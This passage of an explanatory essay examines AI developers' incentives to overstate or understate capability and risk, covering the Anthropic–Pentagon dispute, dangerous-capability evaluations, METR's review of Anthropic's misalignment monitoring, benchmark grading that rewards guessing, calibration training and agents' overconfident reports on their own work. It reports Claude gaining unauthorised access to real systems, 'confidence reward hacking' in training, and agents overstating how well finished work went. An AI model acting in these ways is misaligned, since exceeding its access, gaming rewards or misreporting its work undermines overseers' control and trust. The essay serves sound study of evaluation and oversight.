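This is a good reason to choose another supplier but a weaker one to call Anthropic a security risk, because every AI company trains its models to refuse some requests. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had been worried about "nefarious actors" who use deception, whereas Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, makes the same complaint about contractors in general. The majority replied that it was for the president and the secretary to "determine how best to balance the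 competing risks" (quoted in Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026).

### What the rival suppliers agreed to

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break, accepting the "all lawful purposes" wording that Anthropic had refused. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the agreement still reflected human responsibility for the use of force and a ban on domestic mass surveillance. Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. The two companies may have held similar views about what AI should not do, but OpenAI let the Pentagon decide what was lawful.

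Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of the classified work it ran on Anthropic's models to other suppliers. Michael told reporters that users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok much faster. He also said it had been a mistake to rely on a single model, whoever made it.

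Having several suppliers protects the military if one of them falls behind. It also makes each supplier easier to replace, so one that insists on a limit is more likely to lose its contract. The selection effect described in the first section then applies to estimates of danger. Suppose a system would make a serious error in 10% of its decisions, and four suppliers each estimate this figure honestly, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. If the Pentagon hires the supplier with the lowest estimate, that estimate will average about 7%, so even without any dishonesty the Pentagon will be relying on the supplier most likely to have underestimated the danger.

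Officials can overclaim too. Michael said the switch had "been great", but an official who asked Vincent for anonymity warned the department to "not oversell where we are" and said that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. That is one person's impression, and the official blamed the difference on missing features, such as the ability to build agents, rather than on the replacement models.

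Anthropic told the court that the government's measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. More than a hundred business customers contacted it about the measures, many of them afraid or confused. Yet its share offering in November was the largest ever. A company with many other customers and eager investors can afford to refuse one customer, which would be much harder for a small contractor that works only for the Pentagon.

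### A forecast for the White House

Governments also ask developers what AI will soon be able to do. In March 2025, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy was collecting advice for a national AI plan. Anthropic replied in *Anthropic's Recommendations to OSTP for the U.S. AI Action Plan* that it expected "powerful AI" to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. The forecast supported the company's requests, which included tighter controls on chip exports, more government testing of models and 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027.

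The submission attributed this expectation to Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), but Amodei wrote there only that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026", and that it might also take much longer. The submission presented his earliest plausible date as the expected one. Amodei may have grown more confident in the five months between the two documents, but an official who read only the submission would not have known that the essay was more cautious.

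Anthropic did at least describe what it meant by powerful AI, so that others could check:

- **Intellect:** it would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering.
- **Computer use:** it would be able to use every interface available to a person doing digital work.
- **Long tasks:** it would work alone for hours, days or even weeks, and ask for clarification when needed, like a very capable employee.
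- **Physical work:** it would control laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections.

As of early December 2026, the forecast looks much better than most sceptics would have expected. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis meets any reasonable standard for mathematics. The evidence is weaker in biology, where the CRISPR-like enzyme system still had no known function in early October.

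AI also works on long tasks, though usually with some supervision. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes how Claude translated about 535,000 lines of code into Rust in 11 days, with one engineer overseeing it. But the comparison with a capable employee is less convincing. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and an employee who did that would probably be dismissed. AI is furthest behind in physical work, where a first group of laboratories and manufacturers is still previewing Anthropic's standard for letting AI agents operate devices.

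The forecast's deadline is a few months away, and whether it counts as correct will depend on how people read "most disciplines". Anthropic gave no probability, so even a clear result would be weak evidence about its calibration.

It is more informative to check what anyone could have known in March 2025. Less than two weeks after the submission, researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). They found that the best models could complete, about half the time, software tasks that took skilled people 50 minutes. That length had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster in 2024. If it kept doubling every seven months, it would reach just under seven hours by December 2026, 21 months later. If it doubled every four months, it would reach about 32 hours, or four working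 days.

The record therefore supported a forecast of hours, and of days if the faster pace continued, but not of weeks. It also covered only software, at a success rate few employers would accept from a person. There was no comparable trend for predicting when AI would match Nobel laureates in most disciplines. Anthropic stated the Nobel claim, which nobody could have supported, as confidently as the claim about weeks, which outsiders could have partly supported.

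### Claiming too little danger

A regulator gives a developer the opposite incentive. Suppose a new model would earn $10 million a day, and an honest report of possible danger would delay its release for 60 days, costing the company $600 million. A California law in force since January 2026 forbids large AI developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. Like the SEC's fines for AI washing, this penalty is too small to deter a company that thinks only about money. Lawsuits after an accident could cost far more, but they come too late to prevent the accident.

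A company can understate what its model can do, without lying, by testing it lightly. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 5% of attempts, a tester who tries once will probably see it fail, while a criminal who tries 50 times has a 92% chance of at least one success. A company that wants a low score on a danger test can therefore benefit from trying only once, whereas Meta tried 27 versions of its model when it wanted a high score on Chatbot Arena.

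In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually did not explain why their published test results showed that a model was safe. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on most of the biology tests the company reported. OpenAI still concluded that the model fell just short of giving novices meaningful help with biological weapons, and did not say what result would have changed that conclusion. Google DeepMind supported a similar conclusion about Gemini 2.5 Pro with scores on six multiple-choice tests and no human scores for comparison. Stein-Perlman also thought the companies had not tried hard enough to draw out their models' abilities.

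His critique shows that the reports did not support their conclusions, but not that the models were dangerous. A model that scores well on written questions may still be unable to help a novice in a laboratory, and the companies may have had better evidence that they didn't publish. Some secrecy is justified, since a detailed account of a bioweapons test could help somebody make a bioweapon. But secrecy also protects weak arguments from scrutiny, much as classification protected Edward Teller's claims about the X-ray laser.

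An outside reviewer who can read the unpublished evidence gets around this problem. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right. But METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

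METR agreed mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. That reason will weaken as models improve. It is also in tension with what Anthropic tells customers, who are paying for capability. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have supposed, so someone who read only the public report would have been too reassured. But METR did see those examples, and a company determined to hide its weaknesses would not have shown them to a critic.

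### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Whether AI is speeding up the development of better AI matters to regulators, because rapid progress could leave them and developers' own safety staff too little time to react. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that its own progress had not sped up significantly. AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The company attributed an unusually high score for its new Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment (Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, October 2026).

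In an interview published on 29 November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). In recursive self-improvement, AI helps to build its successors.

The two statements could both be true, although they also fit a pattern of Google DeepMind reassuring people who worry about safety and exciting people who buy its products. If each advance is 20% harder than the last and AI makes the researchers 20% more productive, AI would be a major factor in the gains, but progress would continue at the same speed. The company also released more models between the two statements, so its situation may have changed. It could help settle the matter by publishing its index for the later models.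 Until it does, a regulator who read only the October report and an investor who read only the interview would have quite different ideas of how fast the technology is moving.

### Do warnings advertise power?

Several AI developers talk a lot about the dangers of AI, which seems odd if they gain by playing those dangers down. In September 2026 the chief executive of Domyn, an Italian AI company, made the familiar charge to Axios that such warnings advertise power. A company that says its product might endanger the world is also saying that it is extraordinarily capable.

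The charge is testable. If it is true, we should expect companies to warn about dangers that imply great ability and keep quiet about embarrassing defects. Their warnings should bring in customers and money, and rarely harm the companies. People with nothing to sell should be less worried than people with something to sell.

Some evidence fits the idea that a dangerous capability can attract government customers. In April 2026 Anthropic briefed senior officials on its new model, Mythos, before offering it for defensive cybersecurity work. Ten days after the public announcement, Amodei was discussing "opportunities for collaboration" at the White House, although the president had banned the company's products in February. News reports cited in Lin's order indicated that the National Security Agency was deploying the model. A system that can find dangerous flaws in software appeals to an agency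 that wants to find them first. Fear of a rival can also lead a government to fund a technology, as it did with the X-ray laser.

The February statement to the Pentagon does not fit well with the charge that Anthropic is advertising its power. Anthropic told the world's largest military that its product was not reliable enough for the most demanding job on offer, which is an unlikely way to advertise power. The hundred or so customers who contacted the company afterwards were not asking to buy more. A cynic could reply that the refusal improved Anthropic's reputation with its staff and the public. It may have, but if both boasting and modesty count as advertising, the charge is hard to refute.

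Reports of misbehaviour are harder to classify. The three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July show that Claude is good at getting into computer systems and that the company had failed to control it. The skill might impress a customer, but the lack of control would worry anyone planning to give Claude access to their own network.

Many people with no product to sell also warn about AI. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about its dangers, and the Anthropic researcher who resigned in September did so for the same reason. They could be wrong, but they weren't promoting a product. Domyn's chief executive has a commercial interest too, since a smaller company benefits if customers believe its larger rivals exaggerate how powerful their models are.

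A motive for giving a warning makes the warning less informative, but it is not evidence that the warning is false. If a company that sells flood barriers warns people about floods, the risk may be real even though the company profits from the warning. But the company might have given the same warning if the risk were low, much as companies list routine risks in a prospectus.

Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is seriously dangerous. If warnings are good for business, the company might give one 90% of the time when the danger is real and 60% of the time when it is not. Hearing a warning should then raise the official's estimate only to about 14%. If warnings instead cost the company sales, it might give one 30% of the time when the danger is real and 3% of the time when it is not. Hearing a warning should then raise the official's estimate to about 53%.

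An official therefore learns most from admissions that hurt the company making them, and a government that punishes those admissions will hear fewer of them. The Pentagon is part of the same government as the agencies that assess AI risk, so if suppliers conclude from the Anthropic case that it is safer not to mention what their systems can't do reliably, those agencies will also lose some of their best evidence.

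## How grading teaches models to guess, and how it can teach calibration

AI developers can unintentionally penalise their own models for admitting uncertainty. Most popular tests give a model one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise its score but never lower it.

Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 multiple-choice questions with four options. The first leaves the remaining 40 blank and scores 60. The second guesses, gets about ten of the 40 right and scores about 70. The second model knows no more than the first and has given about 30 wrong answers, but its higher score makes it look more knowledgeable.

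Adam Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI, and three colleagues argued in September 2025 that this kind of grading helps to explain hallucinations, the plausible false statements that language models present as fact. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) summarises their argument. When the researchers asked a popular chatbot for Kalai's birthday, it gave three different dates, all wrong. A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so under the usual grading, guessing scores better on average than admitting ignorance.

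### Where the errors come from

Language models first learn by predicting the next word in a vast amount of text. They can learn spelling because it follows patterns, but they can't work out a stranger's birthday unless the text states it. Kalai and his colleagues proved that if a model's probabilities match its training text, its error rate on such arbitrary facts will be at least about as high as the share of those facts that appear in the text only once. If a fifth of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of them wrong.

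Developers then train the model further to make it useful, and at this stage they could teach it to say "I don't know". Kalai's co-author Santosh Vempala argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about their work, that this training instead makes the problem worse, because it penalises "I don't know" as heavily as an error. Developers often use a right-or-wrong score as the reward in training. Even when they don't, they want their models to do well on famous benchmarks.

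Kalai and his colleagues found that nine of ten influential benchmarks gave no credit for admitting ignorance, including the software test SWE-bench, GPQA and a set of expert-level questions called Humanity's Last Exam. The tenth, WildBench, grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Its rubric could give "I don't know" a 3 or 4 and a fair answer with factual errors a 5 or 6. There are hundreds of other tests, some with many questions where "I don't know" is the right answer, but they attract much less attention than the main leaderboards.

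OpenAI illustrates the problem with two of its own models, which answered the same short factual questions.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Declined to answer | 52% | 1% |

The older model, o4-mini, scored higher on accuracy. For every 100 questions, it answered 51 more than the newer model, getting two more right and 49 more wrong. OpenAI chose an example that favors its newer product, and the models differ in other ways, so the comparison can't show that grading caused the difference. It does show that a model can score higher on accuracy while making many more errors.

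### Raters who prefer confidence

Developers also ask people to compare pairs of answers, train a "reward model" to predict which answer people will prefer, and train the chatbot to produce answers the reward model scores highly. If the raters dislike hedging, the chatbot learns to avoid it.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found that the people who compared answers for this kind of training were biased against expressions of uncertainty. It also tested nine models from 2023, which used confident phrases more often than hesitant ones when prompted to say how certain they were. Only 53% of the confident answers were right.

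The reward models learn the same bias. Jixuan Leng and colleagues showed this in 2024 by comparing the scores reward models gave to answers with different confidence ratings attached. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found that the bias persists in five reward models, including the top model in a major ranking. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. All five models scored wrong answers higher without the hedge than with it. When only the right answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6%.

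Some preference for plain answers is reasonable, because a needless hedge makes a right answer less useful. But a grader meant to reward truth should score a wrong answer higher when it is hedged. Fein and colleagues reduced the bias without new human ratings. They found the direction in each reward model's internal activity that separates hedged from plain wording, and removed it. Afterwards each model scored plain answers higher on questions it had judged correctly, and hedged answers higher on questions it had got wrong.

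Developers may hesitate to make such corrections if customers like confidence too. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people trivia questions with only the opening words of a chatbot's answer, and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on it nearly 90% of the time when the opening was confident, and about as often when it was plain, such as "The answer is". When the opening was hesitant, they looked up the answer about 90% of the time. So a chatbot can seem sure just by leaving out doubt.

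In another version of the game, people saw the chatbot's full answers and learned after each question whether they had chosen well. Five confident errors among the first 20 answers lowered people's scores even in later rounds, when the chatbot's wording had become reliable again. Overconfidence can therefore make a product less useful for some time after the developer fixes the problem.

These small experiments measured whether people relied on a chatbot, not which one they would buy. The earlier research on human advisers suggests that a product that sounds confident has an advantage when customers compare rivals and seldom check the answers. A company whose model declines to answer half of all hard questions could lose customers to a rival whose model answers every one, even if most of the extra answers are wrong.

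### Making errors cost more than silence

Kalai and his colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t, so the model should answer when its confidence exceeds the threshold and decline otherwise.

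With t at 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. If a model is 60% confident in an answer, its expected score for giving it is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6, so it should decline. At 80% confidence the expected score is 0.2, so it should answer. Under ordinary grading, the answer held with 60% confidence would have an expected score of 0.6.

In Backus and Little's model, checking outcomes failed because a wrong guess hurt an expert no more than admitting ignorance. A test designer can remove that problem by setting the penalty for a wrong answer in advance.

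Some school exams have long deducted points for wrong answers, and AI researchers had tried penalties too. Kalai and his colleagues want the instructions to state the confidence threshold, and they want it built into the benchmarks that developers already compete on. Stating it matters because the right amount of caution depends on the user. A novelist looking for ideas loses little from a wrong suggestion, while a nurse checking a dose could harm a patient by relying on a wrong answer. A single model could in principle serve both if the instructions stated the penalty, but a hidden penalty forces a developer to settle on one level of caution for everybody.

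The ranking of the two OpenAI models depends on the penalty for errors. With no penalty, o4-mini leads by 24 points to 22. If each error loses one point, o4-mini scores −51 and the other model scores −4. At three points per error, the scores are −201 and −56, and a model that declined every question would beat both with zero. This scoring can still be reasonable, because a model that is right 60% of the time and cannot tell which answers are right should decline to answer a user who needs 75% confidence.

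### Where frontier models stand

In November 2025, the testing firm Artificial Analysis launched a benchmark that penalizes wrong answers. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software (*AA-Omniscience*, 2025). The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a model should expect to gain from answering only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. Only three models scored above zero, and the highest score was 4.8, by Claude 4.1 Opus. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that xAI's Grok 4 had the most right answers, but Anthropic's models led the overall ranking because they gave fewer wrong ones.

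Scores have since risen a lot. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview once led Artificial Analysis' ranking with 33, and GPT-6 Astra later led with 44. In October 2026 the firm removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Even so, Gemini 4 Carbon leads *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Its score of 46 means it was wrong on about 22% of the questions and declined or only partly answered the other 10%. The published figures for Gemini 4 Carbon imply it was right on about 59% and wrong on only 5%. A leaderboard that counted only right answers would put Claude well ahead. If graders deducted three points for each error and the models gave the same answers, Gemini would score about 45 and Claude about 2.

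Knowing more facts explains only part of the improvement. In the ranking that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57%, but scored only 20, so it must have answered about 37% of the questions incorrectly. Gemini 4 Carbon answered correctly about as often on a harder set of questions and made far fewer errors.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easier to misread. It is the percentage of the questions a model fails to answer correctly on which the model gives a wrong answer instead of, for example, declining to answer. In an earlier ranking, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate, 1%. A model can get a rate this low by declining to answer almost every question, so the rate means little without the accuracy score.

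Artificial Analysis included AA-Omniscience when it revised its main index of model quality, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. Kalai and his colleagues asked for this kind of change, but it isn't yet the norm. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that several other well-known tests of calibration and abstention do not score declining to answer as a separate action on a leaderboard that ranks models.

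### Do models follow the threshold?

AA-Omniscience uses a single fixed penalty. It is harder for a model to follow whatever confidence threshold the instructions state. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) recounts how Kalai's team tested four frontier models on this. All four declined more often as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90%, each scored worse than if it had declined every question.

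Moon ran a more detailed test on 12 versions of small open models. At a threshold of 75%, they declined 20% of the questions on average. Moon then added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or with "I abstain", and the average rose to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have made the models decline more often, but they declined 0.8 percentage points less often. An evaluator who saw only the rise to 91% might have thought that the models were weighing how much an error would count against them, when they were mostly reacting to the wording.

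Moon told the models how likely they were to be right, to rule out the possibility that they didn't know. They only had to compare that probability with the threshold. They averaged 0.04 on a scale where 1 means following the rule perfectly and 0 means ignoring the threshold.

Larger models seem to have useful information about their own uncertainty but fail to act on it. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models' stated confidence changed little as the penalty rose, and the GPT-5 models and Gemini 3 Flash were well calibrated on the easier tests. Yet the models failed to decline when the penalty was high. GPT-4o behaves as if it had its own threshold. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gave it no threshold and found that it declined about half the time when its confidence was near 77%. Moon cites another result in which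 GPT-4o declined 47% of questions even when its instructions set the threshold at 10%.

Instructions do help in some settings. *Efficiency Hallucination* (2026) reports a test in which models had to speed up computer code, some of which had no room for improvement. Without a penalty, the models always made pointless edits to that code. With a penalty set for 90% confidence, Claude and GPT models declined to edit it 53% of the time and Gemini models 27%, and none declined when a real improvement was possible. In *I-CALM* (2026), prompts that rewarded abstention led GPT-5 mini to withhold more of its low-confidence wrong answers from the user and record them separately as best guesses.

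A developer can also have ordinary software apply the rule instead of the model. The software prompts the model for a confidence figure and withholds any answer whose figure is below the threshold. This guarantees that a higher threshold never produces more answers, but it works well only if the confidence figures are accurate. When Moon adjusted the figures to fit one set of trivia questions and then used them on another, the method did worse at a threshold of 75% than the simple "I abstain" line.

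### Rewarding an accurate statement of confidence

Developers can train models to give better confidence figures by using a proper scoring rule, a way of scoring probabilities under which reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, built one into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever earned a high reward. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), has the model give both an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1. It then earns

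reward = correctness − (confidence − correctness)²

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer with 60% confidence earns 0.84, and a wrong one loses 0.36. Complete confidence earns 1 if the answer is right and loses 1 if it is wrong.

Suppose the model's true chance of being right is p and it reports q. Its expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

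The last term is the penalty for misreporting confidence, and it is zero when q equals p. A model with a 60% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.36 if it reports 60%, 0.20 if it claims certainty and 0.27 if it reports 30%. The maximum expected reward is p², so the model is also rewarded for finding a better answer. Raising its chance of being right from 60% to 80% raises that maximum from 0.36 to 0.64.

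The reward needs both the correctness term and the squared penalty. With the penalty alone, a model could give a deliberately wrong answer, report 0% confidence and lose nothing, whereas an honest attempt with a 60% chance of success would lose 0.24 on average. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this "confidence reward hacking" and show that it can happen in training on practical datasets. Damani and colleagues' formula avoids the problem by weighting the two parts equally, but Tan and colleagues prove that it returns if the penalty gets any more weight than correctness. With twice the weight, a deliberate error earns more on average than an honest attempt at any question the model has less than a 50% chance of answering correctly.

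Tan and colleagues also prove that this approach and Kalai's threshold penalty belong to the same family. Reporting 60% confidence is equivalent to answering at every threshold below 60% and declining at every threshold above it. A grader can score those choices at every threshold t from 0 to 1, weight each score by 2(1 − t) and add up the results. The total is exactly the RLCR reward. A developer who wants models to be careful in high-stakes uses could give more weight to the high thresholds.

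### What calibration training achieves

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, small by commercial standards, on questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would sometimes lack the information to answer. In the table, calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy.

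| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 53 | 53.3% | 40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 37 | 53.9% | 46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 3 | 56.2% | 21 |

The right-or-wrong reward made the model much more accurate, but the model claimed near-certainty almost every time. It was right 63% of the time and had a calibration error of 37 points, which is the error it would have if it always claimed 100%. On the other six tests, it was more overconfident than before training. RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on the kind of question used in training, with accuracy about one point lower than under the right-or-wrong reward.

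A model can also have a low calibration error without its confidence helping anyone decide which answers to trust. For example, a model that was right 62% of the time could report 62% confidence for every question. The model trained with RLCR did better. Given one right and one wrong answer, it was more confident in the right one 69% of the time, where chance would be 50%, but it still gave many wrong answers with high confidence.

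Most of the benefit came from the reward. When the researchers prompted the conventionally trained model to reason about its uncertainty, its calibration error fell only from 37 to 34 points. The model trained with RLCR had an error of 9 points even when they told it to skip that reasoning.

The gains shrank on unfamiliar tasks. The calibration error there was 21 points, less than half that of the conventional model, but a user who takes the new model's confidence figures literally will often be misled. The model also sometimes expressed high confidence in several answers that could not all be right. After similar training on mathematics, the calibration error was 10 points on mathematics and 25 on other subjects. A version first trained on worked examples of reasoning about uncertainty had an error of 18 points on other subjects, but its accuracy on them fell to 43.8%, below the untrained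 model's 47.8%.

Other researchers train models to choose between answering and declining. Most have used a fixed penalty, which builds one level of caution into the model. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) presents a method for training a single model to follow whichever threshold the user sets, and reports competitive calibration with little loss of general ability. Moon had less success with a simpler form of training. A model trained on examples at two thresholds did not consistently follow others. One trained on examples at four thresholds declined more as the threshold rose, but still failed the test Moon had set in advance.

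Training of this kind can also go too far. Moon cites a 2026 study which found that reinforcement learning can produce a model that always declines to answer. If a correct answer earns 1 point and an error loses 3, a model that is right a quarter of the time early in training loses 2 points per answer on average, so it scores better by declining. Once it stops answering, it no longer earns the rewards that would teach it which questions it can handle. RLCR avoids this problem because the model always has to attempt an answer, and the developer can decide later which answers to show.

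### Questions without an answer key

All these methods need somebody to decide whether an answer is right, which is difficult for long answers. Suppose a model writes a biography containing 20 claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being true. The chance that all 20 are true is only 36%. If the grader counts any false claim as a failure and sets the threshold at 50%, the model should refuse to write the biography, although a reader would probably be glad to have 19 true claims out of 20.

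Tan and colleagues describe a way around this, in which the model states its confidence in each sentence and a grader checks the sentences separately. The model could then express high confidence in a scientist's nationality and low confidence in the date of a prize. But checking every sentence takes a lot of work, and developers often use another language model as the grader. Such graders sometimes accept wrong answers, especially long ones, so the model being trained may learn to write answers that the grader accepts rather than answers that are correct.

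For forecasts, a developer can wait for the outcome and apply the scoring rule. Many other answers can't be checked this way. If a manager asks whether to reorganise a department, nobody will learn what would have happened under the other choice. Developers then have to fall back on human raters and reward models, which give confident wording higher scores.

A grader who doesn't know the answer to a question may still be able to tell that nobody could know it. AbstentionBench measures whether models decline unanswerable questions, so it is a rough machine equivalent of Backus and Little's answerability check. Damani and colleagues note that, on this benchmark, training models to reason often made them worse at declining such questions.

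## What models say about their own abilities and finished work

Companies now give AI models whole tasks, such as fixing a program or preparing financial accounts, and often rely on the model's own report of how the work went. A model can predict before it starts that it will succeed, report during the work that it is on track, and report afterwards that it has finished.

Researchers test a model's forecast by asking for its probability of success, having it attempt the task separately, and comparing its estimates with its results over many tasks. To test progress reports, they interrupt the work at set points and ask again. A final report needs to be checked against hidden tests, to see whether the result works, and against a log of the model's actions, because a model can get the right answer and still make up how it got there.

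### Forecasts before the work

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to predict their success on 1,140 short programming tasks. They switched off the models' hidden reasoning so that a model couldn't solve a task before making its prediction. Every model overestimated its success rate. Most could tell easier tasks from harder ones somewhat better than chance, but newer and larger models were generally no better at this. Anthropic's Claude models were the exception, with overconfidence that shrank from one model to the next.

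A second experiment tested whether models learn from failure. Each model received nine offers of work in a row and could accept or decline each one. After each job, the model learned whether it had succeeded, and it could still see the whole history when deciding on later offers. Success earned $1 and failure cost $1. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could do half of them, so accepting everything would earn nothing on average. A model that knew exactly what it could do would earn an average of 50 cents per offer.

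GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or its decisions, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the offers, and its profits rose. It had become more selective, though no better at telling which tasks it could do. Being selective is enough to make money if a model can tell even slightly which tasks it is more likely to complete. For example, if a model succeeds at 65% of the tasks it rates more highly and 35% of the rest, taking only the first group earns 15 cents per offer, while taking everything earns nothing.

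No model fully corrected its overconfidence. After a run of offers in which they could do only half the tasks, all of them still predicted success more than half the time. Yet their decisions were roughly rational given those inflated forecasts. This seems at odds with the experiments in the previous section, where models often answered even when their confidence was low. But Barkan and colleagues' test of rationality was easier to pass, because they estimated each model's risk tolerance from its own decisions and kept the stakes fixed.

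### Judgements during and after the work

In a third experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave ten models 499 software repairs and asked them after every action how likely they were to succeed. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on repairs that would succeed, but it also rose slowly on those that would fail. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less overconfident. Models that reasoned at length before acting did no better than the others.

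*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three more recent models on 100 harder software tasks. A second copy of each model estimated the first copy's chance of success, both during the work and after the repair was complete. The table compares the second copy's average estimates with the share of repairs that worked.

| Model | Repairs that worked | Estimate a quarter of the way through | Halfway | Three-quarters | After the repair |
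|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

Here confidence fell during the work, whereas it had risen with the Sonnet models. The fall was about as steep for repairs that succeeded as for those that failed, so although it looks like growing realism, a manager could not have used it to decide which jobs to stop. Confidence then jumped when the judge saw the finished repair, perhaps because tidy code is more convincing than the false starts that produced it. In one case the judge gave a repair a 45% chance before work began, because the agent would have to know an exact setting it could not look up. After reading the plausible code that resulted, the judge raised its estimate to 82%, but the repair failed.

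Bias towards their own work cannot fully explain the models' overconfidence. GPT-5.2 Codex rated its own repairs 23 percentage points higher than other models', but Gemini rated GPT's repairs above its own, and the judge was overconfident in every combination of judge and author. A second opinion from a rival's model is therefore weak protection. In forecasts made before the work, all three models agreed on the outcome of 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared forecasts were right.

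Kaddour and colleagues improved the estimates more by telling the judge to look for bugs before giving its estimate, instead of asking whether the repair was correct. For one small fix, this cut the estimate from 85% to 25%, because the judge noticed that another part of the program would still drop the new information. The share of failed repairs that judges rated at 70% or higher fell from 72% to 45%, although each review cost 52 cents instead of 23. The improvement was partly superficial, because GPT's estimates fell about as much for good repairs as for bad ones, and a simple statistical correction would have calibrated them better. Claude and Gemini lowered their estimates more for the bad repairs, but with only 100 tasks that difference could be due to chance.

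*EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) found overconfidence outside programming as well. It tested eight models as embodied agents, which perceive and act in a physical or simulated space. Before starting, the models generally predicted near-complete success. Their assessments afterwards were more accurate but still too favourable. They also became worse at judging their progress as a task went on. Early in a task almost nothing is finished, so an agent that reports no progress is usually right. Later it has to check whether each new action worked and whether it has undone an earlier one.

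The software experiments used models that are now well behind the best. Current models complete more of these tasks, which can make them look better calibrated even if they are no better at assessing their own abilities. For example, an agent that always claims a 75% chance of success is 40 points overconfident if it succeeds 35% of the time, but perfectly calibrated if it succeeds 75% of the time. It will be overconfident again on harder tasks.

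### Claiming work that never happened

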